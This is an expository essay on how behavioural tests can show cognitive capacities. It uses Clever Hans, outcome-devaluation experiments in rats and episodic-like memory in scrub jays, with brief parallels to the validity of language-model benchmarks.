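# Validity and competency criteria in behavioural tests of animal and machine cognition

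## What a behaviour test can show: the two kinds of criteria

A behavioural test of cognition is a task that researchers give to an animal, a person or a machine to find out what mental capacities it has. For example, a jay searches for food it hid days earlier, or a chimpanzee chooses which piece of food to take while a rival watches. A language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, answers questions about a short story. The researchers record what the subject does and infer something they cannot observe directly, such as that the jay remembers or that the chimpanzee knows what its rival can see.

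Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species side by side, have argued for more than a century about inferring abilities from behaviour. People who test AI systems now have the same argument because they make the same inference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on evaluating AI models describes the practice as measuring performance on a task and then inferring whether the model has the ability in question.

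Inferring a capacity from behaviour requires two kinds of criteria. A *validity criterion* applies to the test and requires its result to depend on the target capacity and not on something else. A *competency criterion* applies to the subject and sets the performance that counts as having the capacity. A test can satisfy one and fail the other, and some disputes about animal minds have lasted a long time because the two sides were arguing about different criteria.

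### Inferring cognition from behaviour

Nobody can observe a memory or a belief directly. People can describe theirs, but a description is itself behaviour, and animals cannot give one. Language models can describe such states fluently, but their descriptions are of limited help. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that these models already predict the outcomes of psychology experiments from text. A model might therefore produce the expected result because its training text described similar results.

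The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's broad definition of cognition: the mechanisms by which animals "acquire, process, store and act upon information". In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) mention narrower definitions, such as computation over representations or an emergent property of a complex system. On Shettleworth's definition, a bee that learns which flowers hold nectar has cognition, so researchers are usually trying to infer which mechanism produced a behaviour, rather than whether any cognition was involved.

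One kind of mechanism uses an *internal representation*: an inner state that carries information about something, can stand in for it when it is absent, and guides behaviour. Someone who steps around a chair they can't see in a dark room is using a representation of the chair. If somebody has moved the chair, the person will still step around the place where it used to be. This error is a misrepresentation, and Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan’s Canon, Meet Hume’s Dictum* (2013), reports a consensus among philosophers that a state which could never misrepresent would not be a representation.

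The walker can also reach the door by using a *surface heuristic*, a rule that works from observable cues and gives right answers in some range of situations without the target capacity. The rule "keep one hand on the wall", for example, requires no knowledge of the room's layout and works in every room where the wall leads to the door. Only a room where the wall doesn't lead to the door would distinguish someone following the wall from someone who knows the way.

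Animals often acquire heuristics through *associative learning*, the strengthening or weakening of links between stimuli, responses and outcomes. In classical conditioning, a dog that regularly hears a bell before food comes to salivate at the bell alone. In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its actions. A cat in a puzzle box tries many things until one happens to open the door, and over repeated trials it does that thing sooner. Associative learning is the standard alternative to any explanation that credits an animal with more sophisticated cognition, but the two kinds of explanation can overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern associative models can capture some textbook cases of cognition, and an animal may pick up information by association and then combine it in other ways.

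The primate researchers Michael Tomasello and Josep Call write, in a passage the encyclopedia quotes, that "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms". Philosophers call this underdetermination. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies the point to language models: systems with radically different internal workings can produce the same outputs, so good output is only one part of the evidence for a capacity. Explanations of a behaviour are *rival hypotheses* when at least one of them does not involve the target capacity. A useful test is one for which the rival hypotheses predict different results.

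### Conditions on the test, conditions on the subject

The literature has no settled pair of names for the two criteria. The pair used here is a working convention, though each name has been used before.

The validity criterion is closely related to *construct validity*, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955 for tests of things that can't be measured directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity for AI benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target phenomenon. Construct validity comes in degrees and involves many checks, such as whether the tasks cover every important aspect of the phenomenon and whether scores correlate with those from tests of similar things. The validity criterion requires only one of these checks: whether the result would have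 been different if the subject had lacked the capacity and a named rival had produced its behaviour instead.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* uses a strict standard from clinical neuropsychology for interpreting test scores. A low score on a memory test may reflect poor memory, a bad day, a refusal to engage, or faking, so clinicians look for a separate indicator of each possibility before they draw a conclusion. One indicator is a recognition test with two answer options. Guessing gets about half the answers right, so a patient who scores far below half probably remembers the right answers and is avoiding them.

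Researchers often do not check whether their tests are valid. Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart (2020), in *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, found that psychologists regularly check the validity of test batteries for humans but have rarely done so for tests given to other primates. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

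The nearest precedent for the competency criterion is Buckner's phrase "competence criteria", which Buckner illustrates with *theory of mind*, the capacity to attribute mental states such as seeing or believing to others. Both camps accept that chimpanzees respond well to what a rival can see when they compete for food, but have largely failed to do so in cooperative tasks. Researchers who credit chimpanzees with theory of mind treat success in competition as enough. Sceptics require the animal to reason about mental states across many different contexts. The same data meet only the first standard, so more competition experiments would not settle the disagreement. Buckner considers the dispute fundamentally semantic, but allows that some ways of defining the term support more fruitful research than others.

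AI benchmarks also have this problem. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of them defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

### Clever Hans

Around 1904, a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums and questions about dates, spelling and musical notes, and Hans tapped out the answers with his foot. Von Osten seems to have acted in good faith. An inquiry that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for the usual trainers' tricks and found none. Hans also answered about forty other people, although only von Osten and a Mr Schillings could get reliable answers from him.

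Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (English edition 1911) describes the experiments that settled whether the horse worked out his answers himself or got them from the questioner. Whether the questioner knew the answer should affect Hans's performance only if Hans was getting it from the questioner. Pfungst, a psychologist, worked mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard and compared trials "with knowledge" and "without knowledge", alternating them so that nobody could blame a run of failures on a tired or unsettled horse.

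Pfungst tested Hans's addition carefully. Von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear so that no one else could hear, and Pfungst then whispered a second. Each man knew only his own number, so only Hans could know the total. They then repeated the problem when both men knew the answer.

| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% right (42 tests) | 8% right (49 tests) |
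| Find the placard with a given word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count the balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

When asked which weekday a date fell on, Hans got 4 of 14 questions right even though the questioner did not know the answers. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew those four. When Pfungst moved to more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans stopped answering correctly.

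So Hans was getting help from someone, and Pfungst next had to find out how that help reached him. He fitted Hans with large blinders and sorted 102 tests by whether the horse could see the questioner. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort does not explain the difference.

This check also had to meet a validity criterion. With an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, Hans kept straining to see past the edge, and in 39 of 108 tests nobody could tell whether he had managed it. He answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans could not see, which meant that Hans answered about half of the "blind" tests correctly and seemed able to answer without seeing.

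The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of the questioners knew they were making these movements. Hans had learned a surface heuristic by operant conditioning, with bread and carrots as rewards for correct answers. The heuristic worked for sums, spelling and music, as long as someone he could see knew the answer.

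His mistakes also fit this account. In a sample series that Pfungst prints, every wrong answer is too high (14 for 8, 17 for 10, 9 for 3). An animal that waits for a signal to stop will overshoot when no signal comes, whereas a poor counter should miss in both directions. There are exceptions, since Hans gave 8 as 5, 6 and 4 in a separate memory test. But his accuracy also fell towards evening as the light went, and he never seemed to look at the things he was supposed to be counting. A *signature* is a characteristic pattern of successes, errors and limits that one mechanism predicts and its rivals do not. Signatures often distinguish between hypotheses when the success rate alone does not.

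### False positives and false negatives

Von Osten's competency criterion was reasonable, because a horse that regularly taps the right answer to new sums without help can add. His test failed the validity criterion, and Pfungst fixed this by changing the test but not the pass mark. The table lists the possible combinations.

| | Subject reaches the pass mark | Subject falls short |
|---|---|---|
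| **Test meets the validity criterion** | Good evidence for the capacity. Hans would have been here had he added the whispered numbers that no one else could total. | Good evidence against it. Hans got 3 of 31 such sums right. |
| **Test fails the validity criterion** | The capacity remains unproven. Hans got 29 of 31 sums right for questioners who knew the answer. | The capacity may still be there. Dogs failed a test of tracking hidden objects because the apparatus distracted them. |

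The bottom row contains the two kinds of error researchers can make. In a *false positive*, they credit a subject with a capacity it lacks; in a *false negative*, they conclude that it lacks a capacity it has. Hans is the standard example of a false positive. Voudouris and colleagues compare him with image-recognition networks, which sometimes sort photographs more accurately than people do but fail on images altered so slightly that a person sees no change, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

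The same authors give an example with dogs. An experimenter hides a treat in a small container, carries the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs search badly in this task, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of an object out of sight. Later researchers found that the dogs were following the container. Several other measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

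In cases like this, the cause is an *auxiliary factor*, something the task demands besides the target capacity. Schubiger and colleagues name the obvious ones for animals, which are the ability to perceive the apparatus, the ability to handle it, and the motivation to take part. For example, most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind, so a puzzle with red and green pieces would test their colour vision more than their reasoning. Researchers have switched to yellow and blue.

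Machines have auxiliary factors that no animal has. Earlier language models often got sums with long numbers wrong, which looked like an inability to do arithmetic. Part of the cause was tokenization, which splits text into chunks before a model processes it and can split a long number in awkward places. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz report in the published version of their comment, *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, that splitting numbers from right to left greatly improved the results. Answer formats cause similar problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that cannot reply in the form a test requires but still assign the higher probability to the correct completion. The book draws on an old distinction in linguistics between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on one occasion.

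Even on a perfectly valid test, the pass mark can produce errors. Lowering it produces more false positives, and raising it produces more false negatives. Buckner thinks researchers set it too high for animals because they overestimate how well people perform. No pass mark is neutral, since the right balance depends partly on how serious each kind of error is. Some philosophers would accept more false positives about whether an animal can suffer in order to avoid false negatives.

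### How far a result should move opinion

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the fault in von Osten's demonstrations exact. Let A be the hypothesis that Hans can add, and C the hypothesis that he cannot and simply stops at a cue. Let E be the result of a trial. In its odds form the rule reads:

P(A | E) / P(C | E) = (P(A) / P(C)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | C))

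The left side is the odds of A against C after the result is known. The first term on the right is the odds beforehand. The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if C is true.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an observer in 1904 thinks the cue hypothesis is four times as likely as real arithmetic, so the prior odds of real arithmetic are 1 to 4. Suppose a horse that can add gets 95% of sums right under any conditions, while a cue-reading horse gets 95% right when the questioner knows the answer and 10% right when nobody does.

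Hans now answers a sum correctly for a questioner who knows the total. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, which is 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 4. They would stay there after a thousand such answers. A result that both hypotheses predict equally well changes nothing between them, however impressive it looks from the front row. (It does count against a third hypothesis, that Hans taps at random. A likelihood ratio always compares two particular accounts.)

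Next, Hans gets a sum wrong when nobody knows the total. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or 1 to 18, so the odds that he can do arithmetic fall to 1 to 72. A second independent failure lowers them to about 1 to 1,300. If he had answered correctly instead, the ratio would have been 0.95 / 0.10, or 9.5, and the odds would have risen to better than 2 to 1 in favour of arithmetic. The trial was worth running because it could have supported or weakened von Osten's claim. The philosopher Marta Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, would call it a severe test, one capable of exposing a false hypothesis.

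That calculation assumes the trials are independent. If a horse that can add gets every sum wrong one afternoon because it has a headache, ten failures are little more evidence than one. Pfungst's alternation addresses this problem because a headache should also make the horse fail the trials in between, and Hans kept getting those right.

### Morgan's Canon and the null hypothesis

When the likelihood ratio is 1, the result leaves the prior odds unchanged, and comparative psychologists have traditionally judged those odds by Morgan's Canon. C. Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of the field, held that researchers should not explain an action by higher psychological processes if processes "lower in the scale of psychological evolution and development" could fairly account for it. Buckner distinguishes two readings of this rule. On the weak reading, a researcher who can explain a result either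 way stays agnostic and designs a better experiment. On the strong reading, which many psychologists follow in practice, the researcher accepts the lower explanation by default until somebody rules it out.

The weak reading is hard to fault, and it has led experimenters to use better controls. The strong reading needs a reason to treat one explanation as more likely than the other. The usual reason is simplicity, but it is often unclear whether a single capacity to work out what others see is simpler than a separate learned rule for every experiment that seemed to show that capacity. Morgan himself rejected simplicity as the test. A better argument is that associative learning is widespread among animals, so any given animal probably uses it. The philosopher Irina Mikhalevich has objected that if researchers credit associative learning whenever the evidence fits both explanations equally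 well, it will look widespread whether or not it is.

Defenders of the strong reading often call the lower account the *null hypothesis*. Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, argue that this statistical label gives the account an authority it has not earned. For comparison, a researcher might use a real null hypothesis to test whether approaching cars make crows drop nuts on roads more often. The null is that cars make no difference, and that any difference in the counts comes from things like the season or the distance to the nearest nut tree. The researcher holds such things constant or randomizes them, and can then calculate how often they alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the data. Statisticians deliberately protect the null. By convention, they accept at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true null, but commonly a 20% or higher risk of keeping a false one.

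*Behaviour-reading* is the hypothesis that chimpanzees predict what others will do from observable cues alone, such as eye direction. Its proponents Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli have called it a null hypothesis that researchers must falsify before they have any evidence of theory of mind. But it is a substantive proposal about what goes on in a chimpanzee's head, not a description of an absence of effect, and no experimental design yields the probability of the data under it as randomisation does for the crows. Bausman and Halina call it a pseudo-null. They add that its supporters accept it as the best explanation whenever nobody manages to reject it, which statistics would not allow even for a real null.

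Pfungst varied whether Hans's questioner knew the answer, so the statistical null for his experiment is that the questioner's knowledge makes no difference. Von Osten believed this too, because he thought Hans could add. The statistical null therefore matches the view that Hans could add, while the "simple" account predicts an effect.

Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that sceptics must explain why their hypothesis, rather than the optimistic one, is the proper null. Mike Dacey, in *Evidence in Default* (2023), proposes dropping defaults entirely because they distort how researchers weigh even the evidence they do consider. His proposal seems logically right. The practical worry behind the Canon still applies, since people do see minds too easily, and a researcher who expects to be fooled will build better controls. That worry is a reason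 to design experiments carefully, but it does not make a cue-reading account true when nobody has looked for the cue.

After showing that Hans could not add, Pfungst separately tested the alternative explanation, that the horse was responding to the questioner's head movements. He listed what this explanation required. The movements had to appear in everyone who got correct answers, and they had to come before the horse stopped tapping. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the questioner and one the horse, timed the order. When Pfungst asked the questions, his head moved first in at least 92% of the tests in every series. With von Osten, whose movements were the smallest, the figure ranged from 0 to 88%, which is weak support in the case that mattered most. The last and strongest requirement was that a questioner who suppressed the movements should get wrong answers, and one who made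 them deliberately should get any answer he chose. Pfungst tried both and got these results.

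## Rats pressing levers and jays recovering food: acting on what is absent

Clever Hans took his cue from a person in front of him, so Pfungst could test that cue by hiding it. Animals also act on things they cannot see. A rat presses a lever for sugar that has not arrived, and a jay digs for a worm it buried days earlier. An experimenter can change the value of the absent food, for example by letting the worm rot, and then see whether the animal adjusts before it meets the food again. An internal representation of the food would allow this adjustment, but a surface heuristic such as "press when you see the lever" would not, at least until the animal had tasted the result.

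The psychologist Anthony Dickinson helped run two well-known experiments of this kind, one on rats (1981) and one on jays (1998). The rat experiment rules out its main alternative explanation more cleanly, because a jay's memory of a worm may fade in the time the worm takes to spoil.

### Belief and desire as criteria

In 1990 Dickinson and another psychologist, Cecilia Heyes, proposed a standard for calling an animal's action intentional, meaning that a belief and a desire together produce it. Someone who opens the fridge to get milk, for instance, wants the milk and believes that opening the door will let them reach it. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, restates the standard as two competency criteria. An action meets the *belief criterion* if the agent shows evidence of knowing how the behaviour relates to its outcome, and the *desire criterion* if the agent shows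 evidence of wanting that outcome.

Showing that an animal meets these criteria requires an experiment. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Heyes and Dickinson write that researchers must determine "what the animal would have done if its circumstances had been different". Fieldworkers can rarely vary an animal's circumstances one at a time.

An experimenter tests for the belief by breaking the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual method, contingency degradation. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets, and the experimenter then delivers the same pellets whether or not it presses. Rats press less after this, which suggests they had been tracking what pressing achieved. The experimenter tests for the desire by keeping that link intact and changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

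The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to this programme on the general ground that nobody can test a hypothesis about a mental state in isolation, since a researcher can always rescue it by revising a background assumption. They also thought the methods took too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, accepted that no single experiment is decisive and gave an example of how their own test could mislead. Rats seem to learn what a food is worth in a given state, such as thirst, by consuming it in that state. If a researcher makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting them to want sugar solution more, they adjust their lever pressing only if they have already had the chance to drink the solution and eat food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who doesn't give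 them that experience first will see no change and wrongly conclude that no desire is behind the pressing.

A more specific dispute concerned omission schedules, in which performing an action cancels the reward. In one such study, chicks had to walk away from a food bowl to reach it, because the bowl moved away when they approached, but they kept approaching. Heyes and Dickinson took this kind of persistence as evidence that no belief about consequences controls the approach. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks still got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

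Heyes and Dickinson answered with the record of a single pigeon, which had learned that a small visual stimulus signalled food and pecked at the stimulus. The experimenters then cancelled the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. Eventually the stimulus no longer signalled food, and the pecking died away. Because the pigeon had stopped pecking, the food returned, and the pecking started again. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials. Occasional success at pecking cannot explain this pattern, because the pecking returned after trials on which the pigeon had refrained and been fed.

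Allen and Bekoff also suggested that an intentional state might cause behaviour without any reasoning from belief and desire. Their examples were a predator's search image (a readiness to notice one kind of prey) and a bee's map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone would recognise such states unless the states could also produce behaviour that was rational given their content. Natural selection makes even unthinking behaviour look sensible in the conditions where it evolved, so the two recommended testing animals in conditions where the usual rules no longer hold.

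That is a good reason to run unnatural experiments, but it does not fully answer the objection, because an animal could have the state in question and still fail the test. Passing the two criteria is therefore stronger evidence for the state than failing them is against it.

### Spoiling the reward

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested the desire criterion with a three-stage procedure now called *outcome devaluation*.

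1. **Training.** Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenters let the rats eat one of the foods and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Some rats came to dislike the food they had earned by pressing, and others came to dislike the free food.
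3. **Test.** The rats went back to the lever, which now produced nothing.

The second food serves as a control. All the rats had been ill and had turned against a food they used to eat, so a general loss of appetite or an unpleasant memory of the laboratory should have affected both groups. The groups differed only in whether pressing the lever had produced the food they had turned against.

The main rival hypothesis is a *stimulus-response habit*. On this account, each reward strengthens a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, but the link contains no information about what the reward was, so nothing that happens to the food away from the lever can weaken it. A rat that represents the outcome could combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now bad.

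| | Lever gives no food in the test | Lever gives the spoiled food in the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Stimulus-response habit** | Both groups press equally | Rats that dislike the earned food press less once they have received it |
| **Representation of the outcome** | Rats that dislike the earned food press less from the start | Rats that dislike the earned food press less |

The right-hand column shows why the experimenters had to withhold the food. If pressing delivers something unpleasant, even a pure habit will weaken, because the animal learns directly from the new consequence. *Stimulus control of habits*, a study in rats, included tests with and without food. The researchers turned one group of rats against sucrose pellets and gave another group harmless salt injections. When pressing produced no pellets, the two groups pressed about equally, so the aversion had no detectable effect.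 When pressing produced pellets again, the salt-injected rats pressed more. Someone who had run only the rewarded test would have wrongly concluded that the rats showed foresight.

In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, with no food present to remind them, rats that had turned against the food they used to earn pressed the lever less than rats that had turned against the free food. Neither group had ever experienced pressing followed by anything bad. The habit account predicts no difference between the groups, so this result has a likelihood ratio well away from 1.

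Other experimenters have since stopped using poison. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a version in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and then eats as much as it likes of one of them. Its later choice between lever and chain shows whether it has connected each action with the right food. Each animal acts as its own control, since being full should not by itself favour either action.

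### Long training, in rats and in people

In 1982 Adams found that the effect depends on practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as if there had been no devaluation. The result is useful for theories of habit, and it also shows that lever pressing does not automatically meet the validity criterion, since the same test gave different results in the same species.

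Long training does not always make a rat act from habit. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported that extensively trained rats still responded less when the reinforcer was devalued. The amount of practice therefore cannot be the only thing that determines whether a rat acts from habit.

Researchers also have to be careful about inferring a habit from a failure to adjust. They commonly label an action *goal-directed* if it changes after devaluation and *habitual* if it does not, but *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* points out that the label is safe only in retrospect, after the unrewarded test. The *habitual* label is the less secure of the two, and *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that showing an action is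 a habit is not straightforward, even though many papers define habits by this insensitivity. The thirsty rats, for example, did not adjust until they had tried the foods while thirsty.

The test for people follows the same logic. In the task used in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*, participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine on a screen to the left or right, and each direction delivers a different snack. They have to answer six questions in a row correctly about which tilt gives which snack. The researchers then devalue one snack by telling participants it is worth fewer credits, rather than by causing nausea, and let them tilt freely without seeing what comes out. A bias towards the more valuable snack counts as goal-directed action.

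It has been much harder to show that long training turns people's actions into habits. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in 2009. Participants pressed buttons for snacks over one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, including two attempted replications of the 2009 study. Four laboratories, led by Eva Pool, then ran a preregistered version and in 2022 reported no overall effect of the amount of training. Their exploratory analysis suggested that the effect might depend on how stressed a participant was.

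A few days of button pressing may be too little to form a habit, or people who know they are in an experiment may keep thinking about what they are doing. Either way, the failures do not undermine the 1981 result, which concerned rats whose pressing had not become habitual. But they are a reason not to assume that a heavily practised action must be a habit, especially in people.

### Worms, peanuts and five days

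Scrub jays hide food and come back for it later. They like wax worms better than peanuts, but worms rot. Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, used this to test whether a jay remembers what it hid, where it hid it and how long ago.

The birds hid food in sand-filled ice-cube trays. Every trial used a new tray surrounded by a different arrangement of Lego bricks, so no bird could learn that a particular spot was always good. A clear cover closed off half of the tray, and the bird had 15 minutes to hide one food in the open half. It hid the other food 120 hours later, in the half that had been covered, and after 4 more hours it could search both halves. The worms went in second on a "4-hour trial" and were still fresh when the bird came back, whereas on a "124-hour trial" they went in first and had been in the tray for more than five days.

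The three groups of jays had different experience of what happens to old worms. In the Degrade group, old worms had rotted. In the Replenish group, the experimenters had always swapped old worms for fresh ones before the bird returned, so these birds had no chance to learn that worms go bad. In the Pilfer group, old worms had disappeared, as if a thief had taken them. For the test, the experimenters removed all the food and put in fresh sand, so there was no food to see or smell. The person who recorded the searches did not know where the bird had hidden each food.

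| Group | Old worms in training | First search, 4-hour trial | First search, 124-hour trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Rotten | 80% worm side | 100% peanut side |
| Replenish | Replaced with fresh ones | 100% worm side | 100% worm side |
| Pilfer | Gone | 100% worm side | 71% worm side, 29% peanut side |

The total number of searches followed a similar pattern, with the Pilfer group showing no clear preference on the 124-hour trial. These percentages describe very few birds, and the 80% in the Degrade group is four out of five. Six of the study's original 23 jays were left out of the analysis because they did not hide both foods in the test trials.

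### Fading memories and learned rules

The Replenish group controls for the possibility that the jays just forgot the worms faster than the peanuts. Those birds waited just as long and still went to the worms first, so worm memories do not vanish in five days. But they searched the worm side less often than on the 4-hour trial, so the memories may have faded somewhat.

The Degrade birds could also have learned a timing rule, "after a long wait, go for peanuts", because in earlier training the birds had hidden both foods at about the same time and come back either 4 or 124 hours later. That rule cannot explain their choices in the test, where they always returned 4 hours after they had last hidden something. The rule "search wherever you hid food most recently" does fit the Degrade group's choices on both trials. The Replenish birds did not follow it, so it does not seem to be innate in jays,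 but the Degrade birds had one pair of training trials in which it would have worked. The 1998 data do not completely rule out that they learned it then.

Later experiments, listed in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025), ruled out many of these explanations. One showed that the birds remember the contents of particular hiding places and do not merely prefer one food. Another ruled out the possibility that they judge elapsed time by the relative familiarity of the places. Researchers had also suggested that a jay might deliberately forget any food it expected to spoil. But when experimenters arranged for some foods to improve with age, the jays remembered when to search for these as accurately as for foods that rotted.

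The most informative experiment resembles devaluation in rats. Jays hid food and only afterwards discovered that other food of the same kind had decayed at an unexpected rate. *Why might animals remember?* reports that they then revised their predictions about whether a food had decayed. A bird that decided while hiding the food whether and when to return could not have done this. The jays had to combine a memory of the hiding place with a fact they learned later, just as Adams and Dickinson's rats had to combine "pressing gives this food" with "this food makes me ill".

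Worsfold and colleagues also point out that, with only two places to search in the original design, a jay that avoids the worms has to go to the peanuts whether or not it remembers them. They therefore gave jays four trays, two with food (worms in one and pine nuts in the other) and two controls that the birds could see but not use until the recovery period. If memory simply fades, searches after a long delay should spread over all four trays. If the jay remembers that the worms are now bad and the nuts are not, its searches should shift to the nuts.

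Only four of the eleven jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to control trays, which looks more like fading memory than a switch in preference from worms to nuts. Four other birds completed only the long delay. Including them, three of eight birds went first to the nuts after the long delay, which is no better than chance.

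Other measures from the same birds are more favourable. Over the full 20 minutes, they searched the nut tray most after the long delay, and in the first three minutes the increase appeared in the nut tray but not in the controls. About 59% of their searches in the nut tray were in compartments where they had hidden food, compared with 24% in the worm tray. They had hidden both foods in the same session, so a general loss of memory would not explain that gap. But the differences in accuracy were not significant, and one of the statistical tests could not have reached significance with only four birds. Worsfold and colleagues think the data add confidence to the earlier findings, but the first searches, which seem to me the least ambiguous measure, add almost no confidence.

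### The label "episodic-like"

Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own past, rather than general facts. The psychologist Endel Tulving, who introduced the idea, first defined it as memory for what happened, where and when. He later added a conscious sense of reliving the event, called *autonoetic consciousness*. Clayton and Dickinson noted that animals without language show no obvious behavioural sign of this experience. They claimed to have shown only "episodic-like" memory, which meets Tulving's earlier, behavioural standard and leaves open whether the animal relives the event.

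The label "episodic-like memory" changes the competency criterion. Jays cannot report an experience, so they are tested on whether they can use the what, where and when of an event. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) sets out the full standard. The animal must recall all three kinds of information (content), hold them together as a single memory (structure), and be able to use them in ways that were not fixed when the memory formed (flexibility). Scrub jays have met all three conditions, but most studies of other species have tested only for content.

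The new criterion may be too weak to support the conclusions people want to draw from it. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, points out that someone can know that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776 without remembering the occasion. People can also vividly remember meeting someone but have no idea where or when. A jay might likewise keep track of facts, such as "there are worms on the left and they are bad by now", without remembering hiding the worms.

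Zentall prefers to ask an animal an unexpected question about something it had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just been fed and a green light if they had not. Separately, they learned that vertical lines led to food and horizontal lines did not. The experimenters then occasionally followed the line task with the red and green lights, and the pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time. When the lines led to the opposite of the usual outcome, accuracy rose to over 80%, so the birds were not just reporting what the lines normally predicted. But the question came immediately after the food, and a trace of having just eaten might be enough to answer it.

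Even people do not provide a clear benchmark. Davies and Clayton report that humans sometimes fail episodic-like memory tasks altogether, and that doing well on one kind does not necessarily mean doing well on another. Either auxiliary factors in these tasks cause people to fail, or the tasks measure several different abilities under one name.

A modest label does not make a test more valid. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* describes apes that found rewards by associating them with locations, without combining what, where and when. Calling their performance "episodic-like" because they found rewards would have been just as wrong as calling it episodic.

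### The validity cycle

In the jay research, scientists report a capacity, critics propose another explanation, and a new control rules out that explanation but not the next one. Beasley (2023), in *Towards a Mature Science of Other Minds*, calls this trap the "validity cycle" and lists episodic memory, theory of mind, flexible planning and the concept of death as examples.

Beasley identifies three causes, and the jays illustrate each. The first is weak theory. Tulving's definition of episodic memory changed, and neither version gives much detail about what a bird with such a memory should do. The second is underspecified hypotheses. "Jays remember when they hid the worms" could mean that they store something like a date, track elapsed time, or judge how long ago it was by how faint the memory is, and these possibilities would produce different mistakes. The third is experiments whose results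 fit more than one explanation. For example, a jay with two places to search has to choose one to avoid the other.

Adding controls addresses only the third cause. A control can rule out a particular rival explanation, but researchers cannot use it to determine which rivals matter or when they have ruled out enough of them. Beasley's proposed remedies therefore include more formal theories and a search for signatures of each capacity.

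Beasley also doubts that replication can settle much at this stage, arguing that researchers should demand that a result replicate only if they adequately understand the causal mechanism behind it. Otherwise, a failed replication could mean either that the original finding was false or that something changed that nobody knew was important. The four-tray experiment, for example, shortened the long delay from 124 to 76 hours, used birds between 7 and 17 years old, and swapped sand for wood chips, and no theory of jay memory predicts how much these differences should matter. Still, researchers learn that such details matter by running replications, and they would be slow to discover their mistakes if they waited for a good theory first.

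### Consistent with a representation

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, cite scrub jays' recovery of food as behaviour that is "consistent with" internal representations of what happened, where and when. They argue that data that are only consistent with an explanation cannot rule out plausible alternatives. Researchers do not agree on what would demonstrate a representation, so the standard keeps changing. Barton and Barrett suggest that the question may be impossible to answer, and that researchers should stop looking for a kind of cognition separate from the systems an animal uses to sense and move.

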